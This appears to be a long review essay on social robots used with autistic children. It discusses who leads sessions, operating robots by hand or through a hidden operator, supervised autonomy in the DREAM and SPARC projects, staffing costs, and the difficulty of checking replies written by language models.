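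However, looking at the robot counted as attending, and pupils spent 37 per cent of the time doing so on average. By subtraction, they spent about 29 per cent looking at the teacher and the board, roughly half as much as in an ordinary lesson. One boy's time looking at the teacher fell from 35 to 5 per cent. This hardly matters during roll call, when pupils need only hear their names, but it would matter if the teacher were trying to show them something while the robot stood there. The pupils were also new to the robot, so they may have looked at it more than they otherwise would.

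When NAO called the first pair of pupils to stand, a boy from another pair stood up too, and he sat down after the teacher prompted him. The robot could give the instruction to the group, but the teacher still had to help the child who misunderstood it.

### Prompting and judging

In most of these studies, a person decided whether the child had responded correctly. Zheng and colleagues tried to automate that step for joint attention with children aged about one and a half to three. Their NAO robot turned its head towards a target and used recorded speech and pointing as further prompts. The system tracked where the child was looking and played a ten-second clip from a children's television programme as a reward when it registered success or ran out of prompts. The review *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes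 the trial, in which twenty children either had four ten-minute sessions or continued their usual care while waiting for them.

The differences between the groups were small and not significant. Within the sessions, some children improved significantly and others got worse, and Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues report the conclusion that such a system may not suit every young autistic child. Four short sessions are a weak test, but the children who got worse show what an adult would need to watch for after handing both prompting and judging to the system. It could register whether a toddler had looked at the target, but somebody else had to decide that a toddler who was getting worse should stop using it.

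A teacher might accept some loss of quality if the robot saved enough work. *Can Non-Humanoid Social Robots Reduce Workload of Special Educators* (Paul, Ramesh and colleagues) reports three small studies from Bengaluru with cheap toy robots. In the first, five teenage boys had language lessons in which Cozmo, a palm-sized robot on tracks controlled by a person, asked questions and gave praise. By the last session, all five needed fewer prompts from their educators in the two main lessons than in a single first session without Cozmo, but practice alone could explain the change. In the third study, four pupils had four video-call lessons with Cozmo and four without, and again needed fewer prompts with it.

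The researchers treat fewer prompts as less work for the educator, but they don't count the work of preparing the lessons and running the robot. The online sessions with Cozmo also lasted longer, which the researchers took as a sign of the pupils' engagement, but longer sessions are more work for an educator with a full timetable.

In the second study, three pupils who normally needed two educators for exercise lessons, one to demonstrate and one to move their limbs, followed a small drone instead. It rose and sank while they raised their arms, and flew round the hall while they ran after it. One educator gave spoken instructions and nobody had to move the pupils' limbs. If this lasts, one educator could run a lesson that used to need two. However, the team had picked these pupils from 55 partly because they liked the drone, and an experimenter had to start each flight. The team also took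 no baseline with one educator and no drone, on the grounds that the pupils did the exercises badly or not at all.

Another reason to delegate demonstrating a squat and counting repetitions is that almost anyone watching can see whether the pupil has squatted, so the educator can quickly spot a failure and take the task back. Judging a greeting, as with the boy in Florence, is harder to hand over.

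### Who else needs to be there

Few of these studies come close to removing the adults, but *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2022) varied whether a parent was in the room. Sixteen children at a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan played with a NAO robot. A therapist was always present and chose the activities, and a researcher behind a folding screen launched them.

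Across all sixteen children, the parents' presence made no significant difference to any of eleven measures, but verbal and non-verbal children showed opposite patterns. The eleven non-verbal children were somewhat more engaged with a parent there, scoring 3.3 out of 5 against 3.0 without. The five verbal children spoke about 15 words in a session with a parent and 51 without. The researchers suggest this was partly because the parents spoke for them. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the team tested many measures in several subgroups, so one or both may be due to chance. They still fit what a teacher might expect. One mother pushed her child towards the robot at the first meeting, and the child was afraid of it in later sessions.

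The therapist was present throughout the study, so it does not support leaving a child alone with a robot. It does suggest that an adult who takes part should know when to stay quiet.

### Does the skill reach other people?

Generalisation is the best reason for keeping an adult in the exchange. A child who greets a robot in order to learn to greet people needs to practise with people at some point. A clinic at Brigham Young University in Utah built its robot sessions around this. In *Incorporating a Robot into an Autism Therapy Team*, Goodrich, Colton and colleagues (2012) limited the robot to about 10 of every 50 minutes of available therapy time. They chose the limit on ethical grounds before the work began, then found that it also suited their goal, because practice with a robot is less likely to produce social skills with humans than practice with a clinician.

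The robot, Troy, had movable arms and a screen for a face. In a typical game, it pushed a toy truck to the child, and the main clinician asked the child to push it back. A second clinician guided the child's hands if necessary. Then the robot and the clinician pushed the truck to each other, and finally the clinician and the child played the game without the robot. The main clinician triggered Troy's movements with a Nintendo Wii remote.

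Two boys, aged three and eight, had sixteen such sessions over three months. Before and after treatment, the team tested them without the robot, pairing them with a parent, their clinicians and an adult they did not know. The younger boy started 11 social exchanges in the tests before treatment and 120 in the tests after it. The older boy started 48 before and 65 after. Neither had made marked progress in the previous six months. These tests were the right way to check whether the gains generalised, but there was no control group, and both boys had 40 minutes of ordinary therapy in every session. The robot may have made that therapy work better, or the boys may have been ready to improve.

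The other evidence is mixed, and an adult's presence alone does not produce generalisation. In the Dutch trial, any benefit appeared in the parents' ratings but not the teachers', and in the therapists' tests the two treatment groups did not differ in how often children spontaneously started an exchange. In the French centres, an educator took part in every exchange, and the children still turned towards the robot.

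In *The impact of robotic intervention on joint attention in children with autism*, Kumazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2018) had children practise joint attention for five minutes with a person, five with a small robot called CommU, and five with a person again. A control group worked with a person throughout. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention*, the autistic children did better with CommU than with the person, and afterwards they did better with the person too. Fifteen minutes in one room is a very limited test of whether a skill carries over, but the children did learn something with the robot that carried over to a human partner.

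This weakens the case for an adult in every exchange. A child could practise with the robot first and with a person afterwards, in the same session or the next. Generalisation does require time with people, and a fixed limit on robot time is a simple way to protect it. The Utah team tried only one limit, a fifth of the session, so their study does not show that this is the right share. In the Dutch trial, the robot's share of the planned treatment time was about 22 per cent, so that trial does not show what happens at half.

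The argument also does not settle who should lead, since the child's partner in a game need not choose the next one.

### What would test who leads

Hardly any of these studies can say whether it matters who leads, because they changed something else.

| Study | Who decided the next step | Who ran the robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteban and colleagues | Protocol and operator | A remote operator | Human partner |
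| Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues | Therapist | The same therapist | Same treatment without robot; usual care |
| Kostrubiec and Kruck | Educator, within a fixed script | A second person | Plain ball |
| Zheng and colleagues | Program | Nobody, during the trial | Waiting list |
| Paul and colleagues, language lessons | Lesson plan and educator | A person, remotely | Lessons without robot |
| Feng and colleagues | Lesson plan and teacher | Staff behind a mirror | Ordinary lessons |
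| Amirova and colleagues | Therapist | A hidden researcher | Parent absent |
| Goodrich and colleagues | Main clinician | The same clinician | Before treatment |

In studies where a person chose the next step, a person usually chose it in the comparison sessions too. Zheng's program selected the next step itself, but the children in the other group had no matching sessions led by a person.

*A Multimodal UX-Oriented Evaluation of Robot-Mediated Activities for Children with ASD* (Aguayo-Mauri, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Seven autistic pupils at three Spanish schools played language games over two weeks, first with a NAO robot and then, for the last three sessions, with their teacher. The paper calls these sessions "robot-led" and "teacher-led". All seven answered faster with the teacher, but they made fewer spontaneous remarks. Accuracy did not differ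 significantly.

The teacher's sessions always came last, so practice may explain both results. When the pupils repeated the same activities, their typical response time fell from 2.5 to 1.3 seconds and they responded spontaneously less often, the same pattern as when the teacher replaced the robot. Response times fell more for pupils who moved to the teacher than for those who stayed with the robot, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out practice. Staff and researchers had also jointly planned the activities for both kinds of session, so the robot "led" mainly by speaking.

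Pooling more studies does not solve the problem. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (2026) combines 66 studies of children in general, with 3,468 participants, and finds a small-to-moderate benefit. Of the features it examined, only the robot's role made a significant difference to the size of the benefit, but we can't tell from a role such as tutor or companion who decided the next step.

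A proper test would keep the robot, the exercises and the adults the same and change only who chooses the next exercise. In one group, the teacher would choose each exercise on a tablet and the robot would carry it out. In a second group, software would choose from the same list while the teacher sat in the same place with the same tablet, able to stop the session but not to redirect it. Two further groups, in which a person instead of the robot carried out the teacher's or the software's choices, would show whether the result depends on using a robot. Several teachers would have to take part so that one gifted teacher could not decide the result.

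The sessions would need to continue until the robot was no longer new to the children. Assessors who did not know which group each child was in would then test the skill without the robot, in another room with an unfamiliar adult, and again some months later. In the software groups, the teacher could also note each time they would have chosen differently. Those notes would show whether the software did well because its choices matched the teacher's or because they differed and turned out better.

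The drawback is the number of children needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 children per group. For a fifth of a standard deviation, which may be more realistic when only the choice of exercise changes, they need nearly 400 per group. The Dutch trial had 25 children in total. Even a clear result would apply only to the software and teachers tested, and a new version of the software could reverse it.

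## Operating the robot by hand

In most studies of what a robot can teach, a person chose the robot's words and gestures. Therapists and teachers who use robots in daily work often do the same. Operating a robot takes skill and draws the operator's attention away from the child, so it matters whether the teacher or someone else does it. It also matters whether the child knows that a person is controlling the robot.

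### At the controls

Peerbots, a free app that runs on ordinary phones and tablets, is a fairly typical control system. The adult sees a screen of buttons, each with a line for the robot to speak. The adult writes most of the lines before the session and sorts them into groups, such as greetings or a game, but can also type new ones during the session. Romero (2023) explains in *Empowering Special Education Teachers* that a therapist can also label each line with its goal and the skill level it requires. The therapist can then use the session record to judge the child's progress.

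If a child asks the robot whether it likes trains, the adult has to decide on an answer, look down, find the right group and the right button, and press it. The app then sends the line to the robot, which says it. Only then can the adult look up to see how the child reacted. If no button fits, the adult has to type the answer. At forty words a minute, a ten-word answer takes fifteen seconds to type, while a person in conversation would reply in about one second.

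Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Session*, interviewed nine people who had operated robots in sessions with neurodivergent children, a group that includes autistic children and those with ADHD or dyslexia. An occupational therapist said the biggest struggle was keeping up with the conversation, and had made buttons for the robot to say "let me think about that" until the real answer was ready. A dance therapist wrote many lines beforehand to avoid typing, but sometimes couldn't find the right one. Another interviewee described missing a teaching opportunity while looking for a button.

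Delays are more harmful in drills than in casual conversation. Eight therapists at a clinic in Michigan operated Pepper to teach autistic children to recognise emotions, in sessions they had designed without a researcher's help. In the discrete-trial format they used, praise or correction has to come within about five seconds of the child's response. If it comes later, it may reward whatever the child has done in the meantime. The therapists tried two sets of controls, with nine trials on each. The first was desktop software that played gestures and phrases they had prepared, but they complained that it took too long to pick one and for Pepper to start it. The second was a virtual-reality headset that let Pepper copy their speech and movements almost at once, but they couldn't see how the robot looked to the child, or much of the room around it. Several wanted a mixture of the two, with ready-made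 gestures and a microphone for speaking through the robot.

### Who the child thinks is talking

A teacher can operate the robot openly, sitting near the child with the tablet in view. In a Wizard of Oz set-up, a hidden second person operates it instead. This person can concentrate on the robot while the teacher watches the child, but the teacher cannot easily ask for a change without the child hearing. Elbeleidy (2024) calls professionals who operate robots "care wizards", which is a little confusing because they need not be hidden.

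The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) records two ethical objections to hiding the operator: it deceives the child, and it requires the operator to deceive. Deceiving someone means deliberately giving them a belief you know is false, so researchers deceive a child who comes to think, as they intend, that the robot is answering by itself. They don't deceive a child who has no view about where the robot's words come from. Many two-year-olds and some older children with intellectual disabilities may have no such view, although an adult can't easily tell which children these are.

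Operating the robot in the open doesn't remove the problem. When the battery fell to about ten per cent, one behaviour technician in the interviews pressed a button that made the robot say it was sleepy and needed a nap. If a child wanted the robot to read a book that nobody had typed in, the technician said the robot was tired. Adults often say such things about toys, and most people would call it play. Many children enjoy a puppet while knowing there is a hand inside, but an autistic child who takes statements literally may not realise that the adult is pretending, and might worry about a robot that is always tired.

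A more serious concern is that a hidden operator hears what the child says to the robot without the child knowing. All nine interviewees thought that robots helped children to feel safe, partly because a robot doesn't seem to judge them. A child might therefore tell a robot something that they would not tell an adult. If an adult is sitting there with a tablet, the child can at least see who else is listening. This matters when the session is about feelings or family, though hardly at all when the child is practising "hello".

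The simplest remedy is to show the child the controls and let them press a few buttons. Experience at a specialist nursery in Hertfordshire suggests that this will not spoil the effect, which is the usual worry. Children there could work Kaspar's keypad themselves, and they liked it so much that staff thought they were overusing it and leaving the adult out.

### The case for staying at the controls

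Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) argue that remote operation is often the right choice, though many researchers treat it as a stopgap until robots can manage alone. They examined five years of research on human-robot interaction and found that researchers working on assistive robots were overwhelmingly building or imagining autonomous ones, without explaining why they had chosen that level of autonomy. They also consulted existing guidelines on how much autonomy a robot should have and found that, for many kinds of assistive work, these supported something much closer to remote operation.

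When the task is important and the person is vulnerable, someone should be able to step in immediately if something goes wrong, and it should be clear afterwards who was responsible. A therapist operating the robot meets both conditions. Elbeleidy and colleagues add that an operated robot has two users, the child and the operator, and its usefulness depends on both, so a study that measures only the child is incomplete.

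Elbeleidy's group has since added other reasons. In the interview study, they argue that an expert in the session can help the child carry a skill over from the robot to people, and that a robot is cheaper if it doesn't need sensors and software to make its own decisions. Elbeleidy, Reddy and Williams also argue, in *The Invisible Labor of Authoring Dialogue for Teleoperated Socially Assistive Robots*, that the engineers who build an autonomous robot also build in its teaching content, and so take over decisions that belong to therapists and teachers. The argument about cost is becoming outdated now that NAO can run activities on ChatGPT, but the one about power still applies because somebody other than the teacher decides how such software behaves.

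The argument from responsibility is a convincing reason to have a qualified adult who can step in, but being able to block the robot's proposed actions may be enough. The argument supports having the adult choose every line only if the robot's own choices are so poor, or so hard to check, that choosing is safer or less work than checking. That was easy to believe in 2022, but conversational software has improved enormously since then, so researchers would need to test that assumption again.

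The robots researchers imagine also differ from the ones they use with children. Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues (2025), in *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, reviewed 20 studies from the previous ten years. Cerebral palsy is a group of lifelong conditions that affect movement and posture, often with speech or learning difficulties. The reviewers class ten studies as led by a therapist, nine as mixed, and only two as either fully autonomous or not specified. (That makes 21, so they presumably counted one study twice.) In the mixed studies, a therapist typically set the goals and the robot then ran the exercises.

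Full autonomy was rare, but therapists were not necessarily operating the other robots by hand, since the reviewers' "therapist-led" group includes robots that played fixed scripts. The rarity of full autonomy also doesn't show that it works badly, because the robots may not have been capable of it. Speech recognition has trouble with the slurred speech that is common in cerebral palsy, and one team in the review had to collect 429 Japanese sentences to improve it.

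### What nine practitioners needed

The 2023 interviews included nine people: six qualified therapists, one educator, and two people with no therapy qualifications but long experience of running sessions with robots. From these interviews, the researchers describe therapy as two cycles, one inside the other. The outer cycle takes months or years. The therapist assesses the child, agrees goals with parents, teachers and often an insurance company, prepares activities, carries them out and reviews the results. The inner cycle repeats much the same steps in minutes during a session, when the therapist has nobody to consult. For example, the therapist sees that the child is bored, works out why, picks another game and starts it.

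Robot research mostly focuses on the inner cycle, but the practitioners talked at length about the outer cycle, and their six kinds of need cover both.

| Need | What practitioners described | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writing far more lines than the session will use | Separate screens for writing lines and for operating |
| Variety | Changing activities until one suits the child | Blanks to fill with a child's favourite colour or team |
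| Awareness | Watching the child, the room, the battery and the screen | As little distraction as possible |
| Adaptability | Dropping the plan when the child needs something else | Quick ways to add lines, and power to override any automation |
| Documentation | Using notes from colleagues, teachers and parents | Shared notes that show who wrote what |
| Evaluation | Judging progress and revising the goals | Progress reports, with the judging left to the therapist |

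Much of the advice is to do more of the work before the session. Therapists already do this without robots. The dance therapist would prepare about 85 minutes of music for a session of 45 minutes or an hour. A robot requires more preparation because it can say only what somebody has written for it. The behaviour technician, planning a game about colours, had to type in random colours in case a child asked for one.

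Writing the robot's lines is often unpaid work. Elbeleidy and colleagues point out in their paper on invisible labour that American therapists are generally paid by the hour for time with clients. In 2016, only about 44 per cent of teachers received extra pay for extracurricular activities, which is where many school robots are used. Sharing lines with colleagues saves limited time because someone still has to adapt them to each child. Better writing tools would shorten the job, but if work moves out of the session, therapists may have to do it in the evening.

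In group tests by Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2022), therapists who had never used a robot readily saw what it could do for their clients, but they struggled to connect to it and to find or write things for it to say. The special-education teachers whom Romero interviewed in one Colorado school district needed continuing support even though they had already operated robots in class.

The nine practitioners were keen on robots, and one called them the best tool their organisation had found. But the researchers had reached them through a collaborator who builds such robots, and 13 of the 22 people they approached did not take part. One of the nine had left therapy to found a robot company. Therapists who tried operating a robot and gave up are probably missing from the sample. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the work involves, but not of how many therapists would think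 it worth the effort.

### The cost in adults

Advocates of more autonomy cite the same workload. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) open by suggesting that a partly autonomous robot supervised by a therapist could reduce the therapist's workload, both during sessions and in longer-term diagnostic work. The DREAM team treated its remote operator as a temporary substitute for software, and the Kaspar team settled on partial automation.

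The main objection is staffing. Having a therapist and a separate operator means two trained adults for one child, which few schools can afford for long. A research project can pay for the extra person for ten weeks, but a school would need one every week. If the therapist does both jobs, the child gets less of the therapist's attention.

Three staff at the Hertfordshire nursery, which takes autistic children aged two to six, ran Kaspar there without researchers on site. The university provided two training sessions, help with the first few sessions with children, repairs and occasional meetings. Nineteen children took part for an average of 16.5 months. Each child used the robot about 27 times on average, or less than twice a month.

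Some of the gap arose because the children could always choose another activity. But the nursery also wanted two adults at every session with Kaspar, and often couldn't spare them, especially in the weeks before Christmas. The room had other uses, and the robot broke down. Its neck motor overheated if the head stayed upright for too long, which could easily happen when staff had to hurry off to another child. The researchers had warned staff about this in training, but when the researchers ran sessions themselves, Kaspar had been their main responsibility.

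The controls also took attention. Adults had to turn to a laptop to change games, then go back to a keypad to work the robot. Staff sometimes lost track of which game Kaspar was in and pressed a key that made it do something they hadn't intended. They asked for a touchscreen, but the university gave them a printed keypad cover for each game instead. Later versions of Kaspar, described by Wood and colleagues, have a card reader that lets the adult change games without a computer. Neither change made the robot more autonomous. Some of the burden that people blame on manual control comes from badly designed controls.

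Better controls don't free up a second adult, though. The nursery responded by training more staff and planning a permanent space for Kaspar in its new building. Staff also got better at telling a fault they could fix in a minute from one that meant ending the session, and breakdowns upset them less. They kept using the robot after the study ended, for about seven years in all, which is good evidence that they found it worth the effort.

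The benefits to the children are less clear. Staff rated each child in five areas of development at the beginning and end, and no child's scores fell. Children who had used Kaspar more showed greater improvement in sensory development and communication, but only the sensory result remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how long each child had been in the study. The study had no comparison group, the nursery's own staff did the ratings, and they may have offered Kaspar more often to children who were already making progress.

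Teachers in Australia foresaw many of the same problems before they had used a robot. Silvera-Tawil, Bruck and colleagues (2022), in *Socially-Assistive Robots to Support Learning in Students on the Autism Spectrum*, held focus groups with 13 teachers and therapists from two autism schools, and a separate one with six autistic adults. The school staff worried about breakages, unreliable wifi and the time needed to prepare lessons, since most teachers can't program. Some teachers thought time with the robot would make a good reward. The autistic adults disagreed. They argued that a robot used for teaching should be available like a textbook, and that pupils who learn differently might never earn their turn. Most of these adults also doubted that learning social skills from a robot was worthwhile.

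The team then built an app called MAX, which lets a teacher make a NAO robot speak, chat, move or deliver a whole lesson. Every screen has a Stop button that halts the robot and returns control to the user. Seven other teachers and therapists tried the app for about five minutes each, and found it easy enough that they would be willing to try a robot in class. But they had researchers at hand and no pupils to look after. The Hertfordshire staff were also enthusiastic at first, but after a month of real sessions they reported that changing games on the laptop could be distracting.

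### Buttons with no right answer

An operator chooses everything the robot does, but the interface limits what the operator can choose and how quickly. Suppose a girl is practising the names of feelings with a robot, and she tells it that her grandmother has died. The operator's screen shows the buttons for the lesson, which are "Well done", "Try again", "How does this face feel?" and Stop. None of them is a suitable response. Typing something kind will take fifteen seconds, and while the girl looks at the robot and waits, its silence is also a kind of reply.

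The example is invented, but people working with real robots have described the same difficulty. The educator in the 2023 interviews said of the robot's responses that "you only have one or two keys". In Hertfordshire, some children discovered that Kaspar gave its most elaborate replies when they misbehaved, for example by hitting it, so they misbehaved more. Staff noticed this and wanted Kaspar to have more replies for good behaviour, but they depended on the university to add them. At the Michigan clinic, a therapist pointed out that if a child had a tantrum in the middle of a trial, Pepper couldn't stop and respond as a therapist would.

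To control a robot, an operator needs to be able to choose its actions, have at least one acceptable action to choose, and have enough time to find it. Adding buttons gives the operator more options but makes each one harder to find. It also matters who designed the buttons, since a teacher who presses a company's buttons is closer to a technician.

A teacher who operates the robot openly can easily put the tablet down and talk to the grieving girl. The robot has nothing useful to say, but the teacher still leads the session. A hidden operator can't do that without revealing that a person controls the robot, and has to rely on the adult in the room to speak first. If the operator presses "Well done" a second too early, in response to the girl's previous remark, she will hear the robot congratulate her on her grandmother's death.

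## Supervising a robot that acts on its own

Supervising a robot looks like less work than operating it, since the adult only has to step in when the robot is about to do something wrong. But sitting beside a robot with a tablet does not make that possible. To supervise an action, the adult has to meet four conditions:

1. They can see what the robot is about to do.
2. They can judge whether it is right for this child at this moment.
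3. They have time to act on that judgement.
4. They have a control that works.

Suppose a robot is teaching a girl to clap. She flaps her hands, as she does when she is anxious, but the software misclassifies this as clapping and the robot prepares to praise her. If the teacher's screen shows only what the robot is doing now, the teacher won't know about the praise until the robot gives it. A supply teacher who sees the praise coming may not know what the flapping means. Someone who has taught the girl for years will recognise it, but can't do much with half a second's warning. Even a teacher with plenty of warning may press Stop and find that the robot doesn't stop in time, because the wifi has dropped or because it always finishes its sentence first.

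The conditions can hold for one action but not another. An adult who dislikes the song a robot has chosen can stop it after a line, so the lack of warning hardly matters. But "Well done" takes about a second to say, and nobody can take it back. Short spoken responses like this make up much of a discrete-trial lesson, and they are the actions an adult most needs to see in advance.

### One trial at the DREAM table

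The DREAM project built its system for supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its own actions but an adult can block each one. Esteban and colleagues considered full autonomy unrealistic and undesirable, because every action in therapy has to suit the child's state and the session's goals, and software will sometimes choose badly.

The child sat at a small table, about 30 centimetres from a NAO robot. Three colour cameras and two Kinect depth cameras watched the child and the tabletop, and the system updated its data 25 times a second. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) explains that the child wore no sensors because autistic children are often sensitive to new clothing and equipment.

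In one imitation lesson, the robot waves goodbye and asks the child to do the same. The child might lift a hand to shoulder height, move it once and drop it. A Kinect tracks ten of the child's joints, and the software adjusts their positions for the child's size and the direction the child is facing. Other software picks the camera with the best view of the face, finds the centre of each iris and works out where the child is looking. A second Kinect tracks the robot and any toys on the table. Microphones pick up the direction of sounds, and a speech program checks for listed key words.

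The system then interprets the movement in two stages. First, it compares the movement with examples that therapists have labelled and gives every behaviour on its list a probability. For this half-finished wave, it might give 50 per cent to waving and 30 per cent to reaching for something (the numbers are invented). Second, it uses the history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well they are doing. The software can also report that it has no usable answer.

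Another program follows the therapists' script for the lesson, which calls for praise after a good copy and an invitation to try again after a poor one. Here the program proposes "try again". If the child had been looking away, the program could have paused the script and proposed something to regain the child's attention.

The supervisor's screen lists the steps of the script on the left and alternative actions the supervisor can choose on the right. It also displays the child's estimated engagement and performance. If the software misreads a small wave as a failed attempt, a supervisor who knows that this child's waves never get bigger can replace "try again" with praise, and the child never learns of the error. If the child fails three times, a therapist at the table gives a prompt, perhaps by guiding the child's hand.

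A few of the robot's actions don't need a person's approval. It blinks and makes small movements to seem alive, and if it starts to fall, a reflex interrupts everything else to limit the damage. Glances need more care because at the hardest level of DREAM's joint-attention lessons, the robot's only cue is to look at an object. A child could mistake a stray glance between trials for the start of the next one.

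The team also debated whether the child should notice when the therapist overrules the robot. Overruling it openly can teach the child that robots make mistakes, as people do. The exercise runs more smoothly if the therapist uses agreed code words, but then the child doesn't know that an adult has changed what the robot does.

### How often the therapists stepped in

DREAM's clinical trial was a good opportunity to measure how much supervision such a robot needs. It ran from March 2017 to August 2018 at three sites in Romania, with 61 children aged three to six. Thirty worked with the robot and the rest with a person. The recordings cover 306 hours and more than 3,000 sessions.

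Billing and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as monitoring how the software interpreted the child and adjusting the robot's responses if necessary. They don't say how often supervisors made adjustments. The public data include each child's joint positions, head movements and gaze, but not the supervisors' corrections. The project's validation results include therapists' opinions of the system, but not the number of corrections.

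This is a serious gap, because supervised autonomy can describe very different jobs. Supervisors were close to operating the robot if they replaced every second action, but if they replaced only one in a hundred, it ran its part of the lesson almost alone. Even a low figure would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the robot was usually right or that the supervisors' attention had lapsed. To find out which, the team would need other therapists to watch the recordings and mark every action that a supervisor should have stopped.

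More is known about the sensing, and it suggests that the supervisors had plenty to correct. The software was weakest at recognising facial expressions, which it got right about 64 per cent of the time under real-life conditions, and it was better at happiness than at other emotions. Billing's team left expressions out of the public data because the readings were not reliable enough. Body tracking failed when parts of the body overlapped, and the object tracker needed a plain white table. In 2017, the speech program understood only English, which was a drawback for a trial with young children in Romania. Esteban's team said that none of these problems was hindering the therapy at that point, which is plausible if the therapists were making up for them.

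Four therapists who had used the system for an average of six months answered questions by email. On average, they rated it 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness, 4.2 for ease of use and 3.8 for ease of learning, though individual scores for ease of learning ranged from 2 to 5. They said that automatic detection of the child's behaviour could reduce their work, and asked for more accurate recognition and a simpler screen. We can't infer much from their answers about how an ordinary clinic would manage, because there were only four of them and they had worked on the project for months.

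Every robot session needed two therapists, one at the side of the table and one behind the child to supervise the robot. The comparison sessions also used two adults, because a person took the robot's place but nobody had to supervise a machine. The project had aimed to lighten therapists' work, but the robot did not reduce the number of staff. In interim results, the children improved about equally with the robot and with a person.

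The seating also made it harder to judge the robot's proposals. The supervisor sat behind the child and could see the robot and the screen but not the child's face, except perhaps through a camera. This hardly matters for a wave, but to tell whether a child was confused or close to tears, the supervisor may have had to rely on the colleague at the table, who had a better view but could not control the robot.

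The software gave supervisors less help than originally planned. In the 2017 design, the robot would detect when a technical or ethical problem prevented it from continuing, switch to neutral behaviour and ask the therapist for help. In the version the team later validated, this part of the software only kept a log. The alarm was still a plan, so the supervisor had to notice problems unaided.

### A robot that learns from corrections

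The robot in the DREAM trial did not learn, so a supervisor might correct the same mistake every day. The team chose this design to keep the robot's responses consistent throughout the study. But the project had also produced SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), a method that lets a robot learn from its supervisor's corrections.

In SPARC, the robot proposes an action and the supervisor has a short time to pick a different one. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot goes ahead. Either way, the software learns from the result and adjusts its next proposals. A robot that learns by ordinary trial and error has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is unacceptable when it practises on a child. With SPARC, an adult can stop a bad action before the child sees it, and the software still learns from the correction.

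Esteban's team reports two early tests. In one, supervisors had less work when the robot learned from them. In the other, the robot learned faster and more safely than a robot whose teacher could only reward its past actions.

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, describe balancing robot autonomy and human control as a core technical and ethical challenge. Their robot helped children at ordinary schools with an educational game. A psychologist taught it during sessions with 25 children, and it then worked with more children on its own, according to *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021). Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that the autonomous robot behaved much like one under a person's full control, with similar educational outcomes. Both robots improved measures of the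 children's play by 10 to 30 per cent compared with a passive robot.

The method suits the way therapists work. In earlier interviews, Winkle found that therapists respond to each client by intuition and struggle to turn what they do into general rules. Correcting a wrong action when it appears on a screen is easier than writing such rules. In Winkle's own project, a fitness instructor taught a robot coach during real exercise sessions, and the results compared well with rules that experts had written in advance. After watching dozens of the robot's proposals, the supervisor also has a fair idea of what it will do next.

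SPARC treats the supervisor's silence as approval, which is its weak point. If the supervisor looks away to pick up a dropped toy and the robot praises a wrong answer, the child hears the praise and the software learns that praising this answer was correct. One lapse can cause several later mistakes. Requiring the supervisor to press a key for every action would prevent this, but would bring back much of the work SPARC is meant to remove.

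It is also uncertain how well the school result applies to autistic children. Twenty-five children would fill several special-school classes, and the right response to one child may be wrong for another. The school robot was also always meant to work unsupervised. Winkle and colleagues would have the expert keep teaching the robot until confident that it can manage, and resume whenever something changes. That is sensible, but once the expert has left the room, somebody else has to notice the change.

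### Showing the adult what the software has recognised

DREAM's supervisor had to look at a screen to see how the software had interpreted the child. In *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA*, Nagae and Lee (2022) displayed this information on the robot itself. Eleven children with developmental disabilities, about seven years old on average, played a game with a seated NAO. The therapist was the only adult in the room.

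The robot asked the child to make a happy, sad, angry or surprised face. Software read the face through a camera, and the colour of the robot's eyes showed which emotion it had recognised. The robot also told the child its answer and asked whether it was right. The therapist replied on a numeric keypad. If the answer was right, that emotion dropped out of the game, and if it was wrong, the child tried again. When the software couldn't recognise a face at all, the therapist could use the keypad to move on.

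This arrangement suits a single adult, because the therapist can watch the robot and the child together and, with practice, can probably use the keypad without looking down. But the correction comes only after the child has heard the wrong answer. In a guessing game this does no harm, and some children may enjoy telling a robot that it is wrong. If the robot used the same reading to decide whether a child needed comforting, the correction would come too late. The lights also show only what the software has recognised, so the therapist has to know the program well enough to predict what the robot will do.

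Nagae and Lee don't report how often the camera software was right or how often the therapist corrected it. The recognition rates they give, 38.6 and 34.0 per cent, come from a later analysis of sweat on the children's skin, which was not used in the game.

Supervision is also easier when the software has less to decide. Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno-Úbeda and Blanco-Claraco (2026), in *Plataforma web modular para terapias de pacientes de atención temprana con autismo*, describe a Spanish system for using NAO with young autistic children, with a web page for operating the robot remotely and software that sets the difficulty of an exercise by using three to nine stimuli, depending on the child's past results. An adult who can see that number can judge it at a glance. If the software chooses the wrong number, the child spends a few minutes on an exercise that is too easy or too hard.

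### When a language model writes the robot's lines

DREAM's trial used twelve scripts, and a therapist could read them all before the first session. A robot that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can check its replies beforehand.

For some purposes, a robot that composes its own replies is much better than one whose operator chooses from four buttons. If a girl says that her grandmother has died, the robot will probably answer kindly, while the operator could offer only "Well done" or "Try again". But a kind answer can still be wrong. "She's watching over you now" may comfort one child and offend another's family, while a child who takes statements literally may go to the window to look for her grandmother. The teacher knows the child, but needs to read the reply to judge whether it is suitable.

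A teacher who reads 240 words a minute needs about six seconds to read a 25-word reply before the robot says it. If the robot speaks forty times in a session, the child waits about four minutes in total, and longer if the teacher rejects or rewrites any replies.

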